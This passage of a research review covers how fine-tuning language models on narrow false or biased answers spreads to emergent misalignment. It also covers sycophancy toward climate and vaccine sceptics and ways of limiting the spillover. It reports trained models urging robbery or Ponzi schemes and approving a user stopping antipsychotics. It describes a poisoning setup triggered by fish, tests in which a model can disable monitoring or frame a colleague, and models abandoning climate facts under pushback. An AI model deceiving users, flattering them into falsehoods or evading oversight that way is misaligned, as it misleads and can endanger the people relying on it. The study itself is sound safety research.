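- **Music.** After training on 100 answers that favoured country music, GPT-4.1 agreed most with the furthest-right party in the German parliament on an official voting-advice questionnaire. A model trained to praise classical music like a snobbish professor moved right on personal relationships but slightly left on the environment.
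- **Supplement marketing.** They trained a model on 50 sales answers in which every claim had research support and every dose was within the range that researchers had studied. Its push-back against dangerous beliefs fell from 0.74 to 0.59, and it approved of a user's decision to stop taking antipsychotic drugs.

The music professor's mixed views are hard to explain as a single left-right setting, but they make sense for a particular kind of person. The supplement model suggests that using only true statements may not prevent spillover. All of its claims had support, but the answers stressed whatever would sell the product, and the model became less likely to contradict users.

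An inferred identity can't explain every result. Models trained on right-leaning economics were also somewhat more likely to choose right over left at a fork in the road, and models trained on left-leaning economics were less likely to. A conservative economist has no obvious reason to prefer turning right, so the models had presumably just connected the political and directional meanings of "right." Graham and colleagues consider the cause of the wider spread an open question.

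The effect also varies between models. When Graham and colleagues repeated the economics training on Gemma-3, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. They scored the Gemma models trained on food safety for political lean but not for credulity, so this replication provides little evidence about how pseudoscience spreads. They also didn't train any reasoning models, whose reasoning might lead them to rely on evidence when answering a question about insulin.

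### Sports teams and an unexpected shift

The direction of a broad change can be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team. One copy was trained on 98 examples naming teams from coastal American states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, and asked both to rate from 0 to 9 their support for positions and institutions such as abortion and the Republican Party.

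Both models changed a lot, but in similar ways. They supported gun rights more than the original model did, which is usually a conservative view, but also sometimes gave abortion the highest possible rating. The original model had put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the trained models spread theirs over several. When Terry asked the trained models to explain unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense.

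Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in general, which the original model normally denies having, or that training may have made them less coherent. Another possible reason is that a team's name reveals little about the speaker. The music answers in Graham and colleagues' study were also short, but they gave reasons that suggest a set of values, such as a preference for lyrics that "aren't filthy". By that reasoning, a model trained to answer questions about vaccines with only "I don't trust that study" might change in ways its developer couldn't foresee.

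### Mixing in ordinary answers

Adding unrelated examples to the training data is the usual remedy for this kind of spillover. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) explains why it might work. Fine-tuning on one subject leaves a trace in a model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text. Amplifying this trace in a model trained on false facts about baking cakes made it write about cake when the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Mixing in unrelated text during training removed most of the trace, but sometimes also made the model learn the intended material less well.

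Graham and colleagues tried this remedy only on their economics models. They combined the 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. For the left-leaning model, the average shift outside economics fell from +0.20 to +0.10 but remained clear in all ten categories. For the right-leaning model, it fell from about −0.20 to −0.02 and remained clear in only two categories, the environment and science. Graham and colleagues think the results differ because GPT-4.1 already leans left, so right-leaning training has to work against that tendency, and diluting it weakens its effect more.

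The calculation about speakers suggests why the improvement was only partial. Left-wing and right-wing economists would give much the same help with a spreadsheet, so training on such answers does little to confine a model's politics to economics. To keep a food-safety model's pseudoscience from spreading to other subjects, a developer would probably need to mix in evidence-based answers about nutrition, medicine and gardening, where a wellness writer and a careful speaker would differ.

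Mixing harmful examples with harmless ones can also hide a change in behaviour from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model answered general questions normally. It never gave a harmful answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The mix of recipes had tied the bad behaviour to anything to do with fish or the sea, even though the poison had appeared only in recipes.

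Naming the subject of the training data can bring back the behaviour much more strongly. *ContextLift* (2026) found that generic data reduced the share of harmful answers from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%, but adding one sentence that named the training domain raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. More generic data doesn't reliably help. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that misconduct on privacy questions stayed high even with four times as much general safety data as training data.

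A developer who wants a model to reject vaccine research would want some of this dependence on the subject, since the model should treat vaccines differently. But a test that uses only questions far from vaccines could miss doubt that has spread to related subjects. A model might answer sensibly about jigsaw puzzles and the weather, yet still doubt every drug trial once a user mentions a clinic.

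### Training only part of the network

Developers could also try to limit the spread by changing how they train the model instead of what they train it on. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this by fine-tuning five open models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users. They measured how often the trait appeared on questions like those in the training data, p_in, and on questions from another subject, p_out. The two rates were closely related:

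Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that stretches out differences between rates close to 0% or 100%, α is a constant, and the slope β is how quickly the trait grows on the other subject as the model learns it on the first. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along the same line, so when the trait spread less, it was because the model had learned it less well.

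Training only the last three layers of a network lowered the slope for unsafe advice. For models trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers. But flattery appeared on other subjects about as often as on the training subject, whichever layers they trained. The wellness tone seems to behave more like flattery, because it was as strong in answers about architecture as in those about food safety, so training only the last layers may not keep it out of other subjects.

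A more targeted method is to find the parts of the network responsible for the spread and keep them fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes neurons (a network's individual units) that affect a model's political stance on every topic from those that affect only one. It freezes the general neurons during fine-tuning, so training changes only the rest of the network. A developer could look for neurons that control credulity on all subjects and freeze those while training on vaccines. This would work only if the model also had separate neurons for its attitude to vaccine research, and nobody has yet looked for them.

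## Training a model to assert what it still disbelieves

The food-safety experiment left open whether false claims alone change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on false answers about harmless subjects such as arithmetic and cooking, written in an ordinary factual style. The models became broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger when they disbelieved the training answers more. Training a model to reject vaccine research means training it to contradict something it learned from a great many texts, so similar spillover is a real risk.

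### Five grades of wrong answer

The first experiment covered four subjects: school-level word problems in mathematics, trivia, cooking, and the rules of sports. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues prepared the training data for each subject as follows:

1. They told a model to answer each question with a plausible mistake and not to hint that anything was wrong.
2. They had it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time.
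3. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five grades.
4. They removed the instructions and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each grade. A further copy trained on correct answers served as a control.

For a trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, one answer in the mildest grade was Madrid, and one in the worst grade was the Gulf of Mexico.

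They then tested the models on two sets of unrelated questions. The first comes from Betley and colleagues and includes a request for quick ways to make money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on bad advice about car maintenance gave a misaligned answer to that request, suggesting robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Domingues and colleagues mention another misaligned answer, which tells users to electrocute themselves. The second set comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute, who adapted it from Anthropic's tests. It includes simulated situations in which a model can disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

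Training on the mildest grade of wrong mathematics led to misaligned answers 4% of the time, and training on the worst grade more than 60% of the time. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned the trained model became. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 on the Betley questions and 0.7 on the AI Security Institute's. With only five grades per subject, a correlation of that size could arise by chance, but it appeared in all four subjects and again in two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B, which makes it more convincing. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though they lost some knowledge after the trivia training and followed instructions somewhat less well after the cooking training.

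### What the model writes and what it picks

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether the trained models had come to believe the wrong answers by comparing three measures on new questions from the same subjects. The first was how wrong the models' free answers were. The second was a multiple-choice test whose six options were the true answer and one answer from each grade of wrongness. They rotated the options through the letters A to F and averaged the probability the model gave to each option, so that a preference for a particular letter would not affect the result. The third was a truth probe.

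| Measure | Original model | After training on very wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers | Mostly right | About as wrong as the training answers |
| Multiple choice | Prefers the true answer | Still prefers the true answer |
| Truth probe | Separates true answers from very wrong ones | Separates them much less well |

The measures therefore disagreed, and both the disagreement and the misalignment increased as the training data became more wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misconduct.

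### One false fact, taught in two ways

It is unusual to train a model on wrong answers to thousands of questions. The second experiment was closer to ordinary knowledge editing, because each model learned just one false fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that Qwen3.6-27B clearly believed, including facts about the Brexit referendum, Germany's cannabis law, Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean.

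They wrote 120 questions for each fact, some of which touched on it only indirectly. One asks whether a British phone plan's EU roaming applies on a trip from London to Paris. The model then answered the questions under different system prompts, which produced three sets of training data:

- **True.** The prompt described what really happened.
- **Instructed.** The prompt told the model to answer questions on this subject incorrectly, always on the basis of one false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. For Brexit, the claim was that Remain had won by 52% to 48%.
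- **Coherent.** The prompt described a world in which the same claim was true, including what followed from it, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

The researchers removed the prompts before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers. The false answers in the instructed and coherent sets were about the same length.

To measure how much of the original belief was left, they applied a truth probe to new statements about the fact:

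surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. Dividing by σ makes different facts comparable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after training the true statements about Brexit score 3 on average, the false ones 1, and σ is 2. Surviving belief is then 1, and the model still represents Leave's victory as true. If the true statements scored 1 and the false ones 2, surviving belief would be −0.5, and the false claim would have taken the truth's place.

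All the models trained on instructed answers stated the false fact when asked, but they differed in how much of the true belief survived. Models that kept more of it were more misaligned, with a correlation across facts of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AI Security Institute's. The 0.96 excludes the fact about Pluto, which misaligned the model more than the surviving belief would predict.

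Training on the coherent answers did less harm than training on the instructed ones for 11 of the 12 facts. The exception was the mitochondria fact, where the two versions did equally badly on the AI Security Institute's questions, though the coherent version still did better on Betley's. Most models trained on coherent answers had a surviving belief below zero, so they had largely accepted the false fact. Even at the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly in these models, so something besides belief must matter.

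The two versions differed most on Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. They hardly differed on several items from recent news, such as Jon Fosse winning the Nobel Prize in Literature. These are only a handful of facts, but they suggest that how a developer teaches a falsehood matters most when the falsehood contradicts a textbook fact.

### Screening the data beforehand

Content filters that a developer might use to screen training data flagged almost none of the false answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran the answers for seven of the facts through two filters, Meta's Llama Guard and GPT-4o acting as a judge of harm. For any one fact, Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of the answers and GPT-4o at most 1.25%. The same filters flagged between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. They passed the false answers because a claim such as Britain having stayed in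 the EU is not dangerous to read.

The researchers also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. They ran the training data through the original model and measured how far its activations moved along eight of these directions. Both kinds of false answer, instructed and coherent, scored higher than true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The two kinds scored about the same as each other, although training on one did more harm, so the scores gave almost no indication of how much misconduct would follow.

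In a closer comparison, the one consistent difference was that the instructed answers scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, perhaps only because the model had been prompted to obey when giving them.

### A shallow change or a deep one

These results create a dilemma for a developer who wants a model to reject the science on one subject. A shallow change leaves the model telling parents that vaccines are dangerous while still representing them as safe, and it may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. A deep change makes that misbehavior less likely, but the model will apply the false belief wherever it is relevant.

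A model may infer what kind of speaker would give its training answers, which would explain the first half of the dilemma. An honest speaker who knew that Leave had won would not say that Remain had. Training can make that answer more likely either by changing what the model takes to be true or by making the assistant more like someone who says false things. A coherent account of a Remain victory makes the first change easier. Training on instructed answers without such an account leaves the model's knowledge mostly in place, so the second change has to contribute more. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did find that their first set of models had shifted most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

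With well-established science, a developer could face both problems at once. For example, the models that learned the inverse cube law through SDF used it in calculations but rejected it when asked to judge it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test SDF, so it is unknown whether such models also become misaligned. Golechha and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 70,000 invented documents raised misalignment in two of four models before any further training. But those documents described reward hacking, so their subject could have caused the increase.

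### Is disbelief the cause?

The evidence that surviving belief causes misconduct is mostly correlational. The comparison between instructed and coherent answers is stronger because the researchers chose which version each model received, but the two versions could differ in other ways. A model told to answer incorrectly wrote the instructed answers, and their wording may retain traces of that attitude even without the prompt. The trained model could then have learned the attitude from the text, regardless of what it believed about Brexit.

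Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues raised the same possibility about earlier studies of emergent misalignment, which they say might be "distilling misalignment" from a badly behaved writer. To test this, they used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to give inaccurate answers. The model received a score for each answer but no text to imitate, and it still became misaligned. So misalignment doesn't require a writer's attitude hidden in the data, though such an attitude could still explain the difference between the instructed and coherent versions.

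Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a simple word-counting classifier to look for differences in wording between instructed and coherent answers. It distinguished them 89% of the time when trained on examples about the same fact, but only 60% on a new fact, where guessing gives 50%. This is little sign of a common vocabulary across facts, but an attitude might show in ways that word counts miss.

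The truth probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the most misaligned models, the probe separated true answers from false ones least well in the first experiment but best in the second. Only the second result would be expected if a model misbehaves because it still represents the truth. The argument that models in the first experiment still disbelieved their answers depends on the multiple-choice test.

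A better experiment would vary the model's belief while keeping the training answers the same. Researchers could use SDF to implant the false fact in one copy of a model, then train that copy and an unmodified one on the same instructed answers. If the misconduct arises because the model still disbelieves what it is trained to say, the copy that already believed the false fact should end up less misaligned.

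### Conflicting results on wrong answers

Other studies have not always found that more obvious falsehoods do more damage. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on either obviously or subtly wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including mathematics and science. Both kinds of error misaligned the model, the subtle ones slightly more on average. This may be partly because the scoring excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Much of the training data was also harmful advice, so the model may have learned to hurt users as well as to state falsehoods.

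Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on wrong solutions to mathematics problems. On average, the models gave no misaligned answers to the Betley questions, compared with the 60% that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found for their worst grade, but they did become more deceptive. One of the deception tests pressures a model to deny a fact it has just been told is true. On tests of this kind, training raised the rate of deception by 31% of the difference between the models' original rate and the highest possible rate. A developer who tested only for violent or power-seeking answers would have missed this change.

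Training settings could explain some of the disagreement. Domingues and colleagues used one-fifth of the learning rate that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report for Qwen3.6-27B. The choice of model also matters. A newer model from the same family, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any of the 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues tried. They suspect that their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only some parts of a network, left too much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

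Low rates of misalignment need especially careful interpretation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates between 3.7% and 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd text. Training on unpopular tastes in art and music produced 5.9% misaligned answers, and training on jokes and remarks about excrement produced 4.5%. The 4% that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found after training on mildly wrong mathematics is therefore no more than odd training data can cause. Neither the scoring method nor the oddness of the data comes close to explaining a rate of 60%.

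*An Emergent Mirage* describes how the length of training answers can mislead researchers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. The original misalignment was therefore real, but its lasting removal was an effect of the difference in length.

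This objection is weaker against *Knowingly Wrong*. For the single facts, the prompts for true and false answers drew on the same seven writing styles, which set the length. The two false versions were also similar in length, and the rewriting instructions in the first experiment specified a similar length. Other superficial features could still differ. They almost certainly did in the first experiment, because an answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the sea is stranger, as well as less believable, than one that puts it in Madrid.

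### Distance from the training data

Even if false answers do misalign a model, the effect may not be equally strong everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that resemble the training data. They collected 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and that a model could answer harmfully. For each one, they measured how far it lay from the training data in the original model's activations:

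distance = 1 − cos(h, c),

where h is the activation for the question, c is the average activation for the training questions, and cos is 1 when the two point the same way. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful each answer was.

Answers were less harmful the further the question was from the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, while the models showed almost no such pattern before training. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, so the correlation would be weaker for individual questions. They reported the layer where the pattern was clearest, but also found it in many other layers.

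The format of the data mattered as well as its subject. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, kept the meaning the same but reduced misalignment in the models' answers to the test questions by about half on average.

If training on false answers about vaccines has the same effect, the model would misbehave most often on other medical questions, where a developer most wants it to remain reliable. It would misbehave less often on the questions researchers usually ask, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. But all the datasets in this study contained harmful advice or insecure code, so the pattern may not hold for harmless falsehoods.

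Distance predicts which questions a given model will answer badly, while surviving belief predicts which training data will make a model worse overall. Distance can't easily explain why coherent answers did less harm than instructed ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used the same kinds of question for both, so the training questions were about equally far from the tests.

### Disagreement about the speaker

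Li, Dai and colleagues also reject the idea that a misaligned model has taken on a generally evil character. When they told the original models to act evil, harmfulness no longer fell consistently with distance. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code, but individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69.

They also looked for a direction in the activations that all misaligned models share. Models trained on different kinds of advice had similar directions, but these had little in common with the directions from models trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

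*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In Qwen2.5-14B, it identifies a small group of directions that existed before fine-tuning and were shared across four unrelated training subjects. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. The two results may be compatible, since Li, Dai and colleagues did find a common direction among datasets written as advice.

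The character, if there is one, is not always consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved badly, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. So a developer can't rely on asking a model whether its training has made it dishonest.

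### When the dilemma is less severe

A deep change does little harm when few other facts depend on the claim, as with Roman concrete, but much more when many do, as with vaccine safety. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured misconduct and general ability but did not test whether the coherent versions also spread false beliefs to neighbouring subjects, so their experiment covers only one side of the trade-off.

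A shallow change may also be safer if a system prompt openly asks for the false claim, which might limit the damage as inoculation prompting did for reward hacking. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead removed the instructions before training, so the model appeared to volunteer falsehoods. They leave inoculation prompting for false facts to future work. Its likely drawback is that the false view would depend on the instruction, as it did when Slocum and colleagues trained models to pretend.

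They also did not test a model that withholds information, which they mention as a separate problem of censorship. A model trained to say that it won't discuss vaccine studies asserts nothing it disbelieves. But if it is trained to say that no good studies exist, it makes a false claim about the research rather than about the vaccines.

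## Climate, vaccines and fringe physics in public chatbots

Most of the false claims in these experiments concern things that hardly anyone argues about, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower or the right temperature for baking a cake. But many people reject the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and models have been trained on their arguments. Sceptical users also make these arguments to chatbots that no developer has altered. How far these chatbots' answers shift towards the sceptics' position is the baseline for judging any deliberate change.

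### Sceptical users and three open models

Models tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. On a settled scientific question, a sycophantic model might show false balance by presenting the consensus and its rejection as equally credible. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for this in three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Some prompts asked about an established finding, such as that human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950. In others, the user asserted a common myth. In each prompt, the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The models gave 135,000 responses on climate, vaccines and evolution.

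A judge scored the responses from 0 to 3 for stating the consensus. The scores stayed close to 3 and barely changed with the user's attitude. Cheon therefore used a finer measure, the rate at which each response included wording that asserts the consensus, hedges, or suggests a balance between two sides.

On climate, Llama asserted the consensus more often when the user was strongly sceptical, with the rate rising from 0.066 to 0.185, and it did not hedge more or use more language of balance. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054, but its tone softened. Mistral's rate rose by only 0.002. Users who sounded concerned had almost no effect on any of the three models, so the models were responding specifically to doubt.

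Llama's threefold increase was probably smaller than it sounds. Another judge compared pairs of Llama's answers to the same question and found the answer to the sceptical user more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

Cheon then trained classifiers on the models' activations to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones. At the best layers of Llama and Qwen, the classifiers separated the prompts perfectly. At Mistral's best layer, the classifier reached only 72%, and a more flexible one did worse. Cheon concludes that Qwen's position stays the same even though its activations reflect the user's doubt, while Mistral's appears steady because its activations barely reflect that doubt.

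This evidence is limited. Judging by the error ranges, each classifier was tested on only about 50 examples. Sceptical prompts also contain different words from neutral ones, so a classifier could separate them without detecting the user's attitude.

Cheon also used activation patching, copying activations from Llama's neutral runs into its sceptical ones, but the result was weaker. Patching restored the neutral behaviour in half of the cases, and in 83% of those where the two runs had originally differed. The effect was not statistically significant, and Cheon treats it only as consistent with the explanation.

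### The same model on three sciences

None of this carried over neatly from climate to the other two subjects. The table gives the change in consensus wording between neutral and strongly sceptical users:

| Model and kind of prompt | Climate | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, established findings | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| Llama, myths | +0.133 | −0.050 |
| Qwen, established findings | +0.065 | +0.061 |

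When the user was sceptical, Llama corrected climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths less firmly. It hardly changed its answers about established findings on evolution. Qwen was more consistent between climate and vaccines, though its strongest reaction to myths was on evolution, at +0.126.

Cheon also combined the three kinds of wording into one score by adding hedging and false balance and subtracting assertion. For each step up in the user's scepticism, Llama's score fell by 0.046 on climate. Cheon's reported differences between subjects imply a fall of about 0.008 on evolution and a rise of about 0.005 on vaccines. How assertive the models were with neutral users had almost no relation to how much they changed, so these differences did not arise because Llama was already as assertive as it could be on some subjects.

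So an ordinary model can treat evidence on vaccines differently from evidence on climate without being trained to. If a developer trained Llama to doubt vaccine research and then found that it gave way to sceptics on vaccines but not on climate, they might wrongly credit the training for a difference that already existed.

### Fifteen models under repeated pressure

A report by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London (UCL) seems to contradict Cheon. They presented it at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which reprints the UN's own news story, all 15 models tested gave up correct answers when researchers challenged them, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with fabricated evidence.

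Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, instead presents the eight in ten as a share of the models, which is inconsistent with all 15 models having given way.

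The accounts also differ on how far the models went. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that every model ended up confirming false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. In the UN's version, which is more cautious and comes from closer to the source, every model gave way but only some endorsed claims of this kind. A model can abandon a right answer without accepting the opposite, for instance by answering that the matter is uncertain.

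The two studies measured different things:

| | Cheon | UNESCO and UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three small open models | 15 models |
| When the user expresses doubt | Before the model has answered | After it has answered correctly |
| Kind of pressure | A sceptical attitude | Disagreement, claimed expertise, fabricated evidence |
| Main measure | How assertive the wording is | Whether the answer is still right |

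Whether the model has already answered may matter most. In Cheon's main test, the model had no earlier answer to take back, and the user gave it no reason to think it had made a mistake. By contrast, a user who objects to an answer suggests that something is wrong with it, and in ordinary conversations such users are often right.

Cheon also ran a small test on climate with five turns of growing pressure, ending in openly conspiratorial language. Its results are closer to the UNESCO report's. Llama's average score for asserting the consensus fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its answers about established findings weakened by 0.38 while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen's score fell by 0.22. Mistral's score, which had not responded to scepticism in single messages, rose by 0.17. The test had few questions, so the sizes of these changes are rough, but it does show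 factual answers weakening over a longer conversation.

Part of any drop in accuracy can also come from how researchers choose which answers to challenge. If a model answers each question correctly nine times out of ten, and researchers keep only its right answers and ask again, a tenth of the new answers will be wrong without any pressure. Researchers can detect this with a control conversation that has no pushback, but earlier studies have not always included one. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment that used five-turn dialogues but never replayed them without the pressure. Still, the models in the UNESCO report answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly, so asking again should lower accuracy by about ten points at most, well short of the drop of 31 to 35 points.

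*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the UNESCO report. It found that models conceded firmly anchored facts in only 1.3% of cases but endorsed users' personal choices in 77.0% of conversations. The kind of task mattered far more than the choice of model, and the user's tactics hardly mattered. Leaving the task out of the paper's statistical model reduced its fit by 0.485, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.139 for the model family and 0.009 for the tactic.

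On difficult logic puzzles, most concessions came from models that could not reliably solve the puzzle. When Yang and colleagues tested two models with maximum reasoning, the rates at which the models adopted the user's wrong answer on the hardest puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

Models may be easier to talk out of their answers on climate because many climate questions require judgement. In the UNESCO report, the best models answered 88 to 96% of textbook questions correctly, but only 71 to 77% when they had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. Scores were lowest on whether two climate policies would reinforce each other, interfere with each other or simply add up, where models averaged 33.8%, about the same as guessing. If many of the challenged answers were to these harder kinds of question, the models may have been unsure of them before they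 were challenged.

If a model misjudges about a quarter of the evidence on climate before a developer trains it to set aside one body of research, it will still misjudge some of that evidence afterwards for reasons unrelated to the training.

### What the chatbot knows about the user

Chatbots can also respond to a user's doubts about one subject by casting doubt on another. *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, tested public chatbots with invented users who seemed receptive to conspiracy theories. According to the news outlet The Nerve, the chatbots gave climate denial content to users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid-19. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called people attending the UN climate conference "globalist parasites".

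Graham and colleagues saw a similar effect after fine-tuning, when doubt about food safety science spread to other sciences, but here the model draws the inference about the user instead of the assistant. A developer who deploys a model trained to reject vaccine research should therefore expect many of its users to hold views that push the model towards rejecting climate research as well.

### Fine-tuning on false climate claims

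An early attempt to change a model's answers about a disputed science produced surprisingly little spillover. In *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on false claims about climate change. The claims came from two existing collections, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a question for each one. Some questions signalled that the claim was false by asking what "the conspiracy theory" was, so the researchers replaced them by hand.

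The fine-tuned Llama 2 sometimes answered a reasonable question with a slogan, such as "Global warming is a hoax". At other times it gave a calm, relevant but wrong answer, for example that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993, when the real figure is about 100 millimetres. Fore and colleagues consider the second kind of answer more dangerous because users are less likely to notice that it is false.

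To look for spillover, they asked the models general knowledge questions, such as where to find the Eiffel Tower. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer matched the correct one, contradicted it or merely differed from it. These are the changes for Llama 2 after training, in percentage points:

| Questions | Answers matching the truth | Answers contradicting the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | −28.3 | +35.2 |
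| General knowledge | −6.8 | +6.0 |

Fore and colleagues describe the general knowledge results as essentially unchanged, and found mostly differences of style when they read the answers themselves. The six-point rise in contradictions is small next to 35, but it may not be negligible. Llama 3 showed no such rise, though Fore and colleagues trained it with a method that adjusts fewer parameters, and its climate answers also changed less.

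The training affected the models' style on every subject. Llama 2's answers to general knowledge questions became 106 tokens shorter on average, because the false claims in the training data were only about a sentence long.

Fore and colleagues suggest from these results that models store knowledge of different subjects independently, but the test can't support such a broad conclusion. The Eiffel Tower has no connection with the climate, and a model that had come to distrust scientists would still know where it is. Graham and colleagues found that their pseudoscience model became credulous about nearly everything, but they scored how it argued, and a one-line answer about a landmark contains no argument. Questions about weather forecasting, ocean chemistry or the safety of nuclear power would have been much more likely to reveal spillover from climate training.

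Fore and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. They gave the model true climate statements to consult when answering, a method called retrieval, or fine-tuned it again on true claims. They also tried three ways of unlearning the false claims. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training so that the false answers become less likely, and gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on material the model should keep. The third method relies on KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. With the lighter kind of training, it did about as badly as gradient ascent. The percentages are for Llama 2 on true climate claims:

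| Version | Matches the truth | Contradicts the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7 | 6.4 |
| Trained on false claims | 31.4 | 41.6 |
| Repaired by retrieval | 59.4 | 22.7 |
| Repaired by fine-tuning on true claims | 59.2 | 17.6 |
| Repaired by gradient difference | 41.1 | 11.2 |
| Repaired by gradient ascent | 24.2 | 44.9 |

Retrieval and further fine-tuning brought back nearly all the correct answers but left the model contradicting the truth about three times as often as before. Unlearning by gradient difference removed more of the contradictions but restored fewer correct answers. Fore and colleagues suggest that unlearning worked because the model could fall back on what it had learned about climate in pretraining. Training on false claims had evidently suppressed that knowledge without erasing it, as with the inverse cube law.

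The study used small models from 2023 and 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. But it is one of the few in which researchers trained a model to contradict the scientific consensus on a publicly disputed topic and then tested it on an unrelated subject.

### Ten fringe papers and a set of instructions

Someone who wants a chatbot with unorthodox scientific views may not need to train a model. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two such chatbots from GPT-5.1 without changing its weights. They used OpenAI's Custom GPT feature, which lets anyone give ChatGPT a set of documents and standing instructions.

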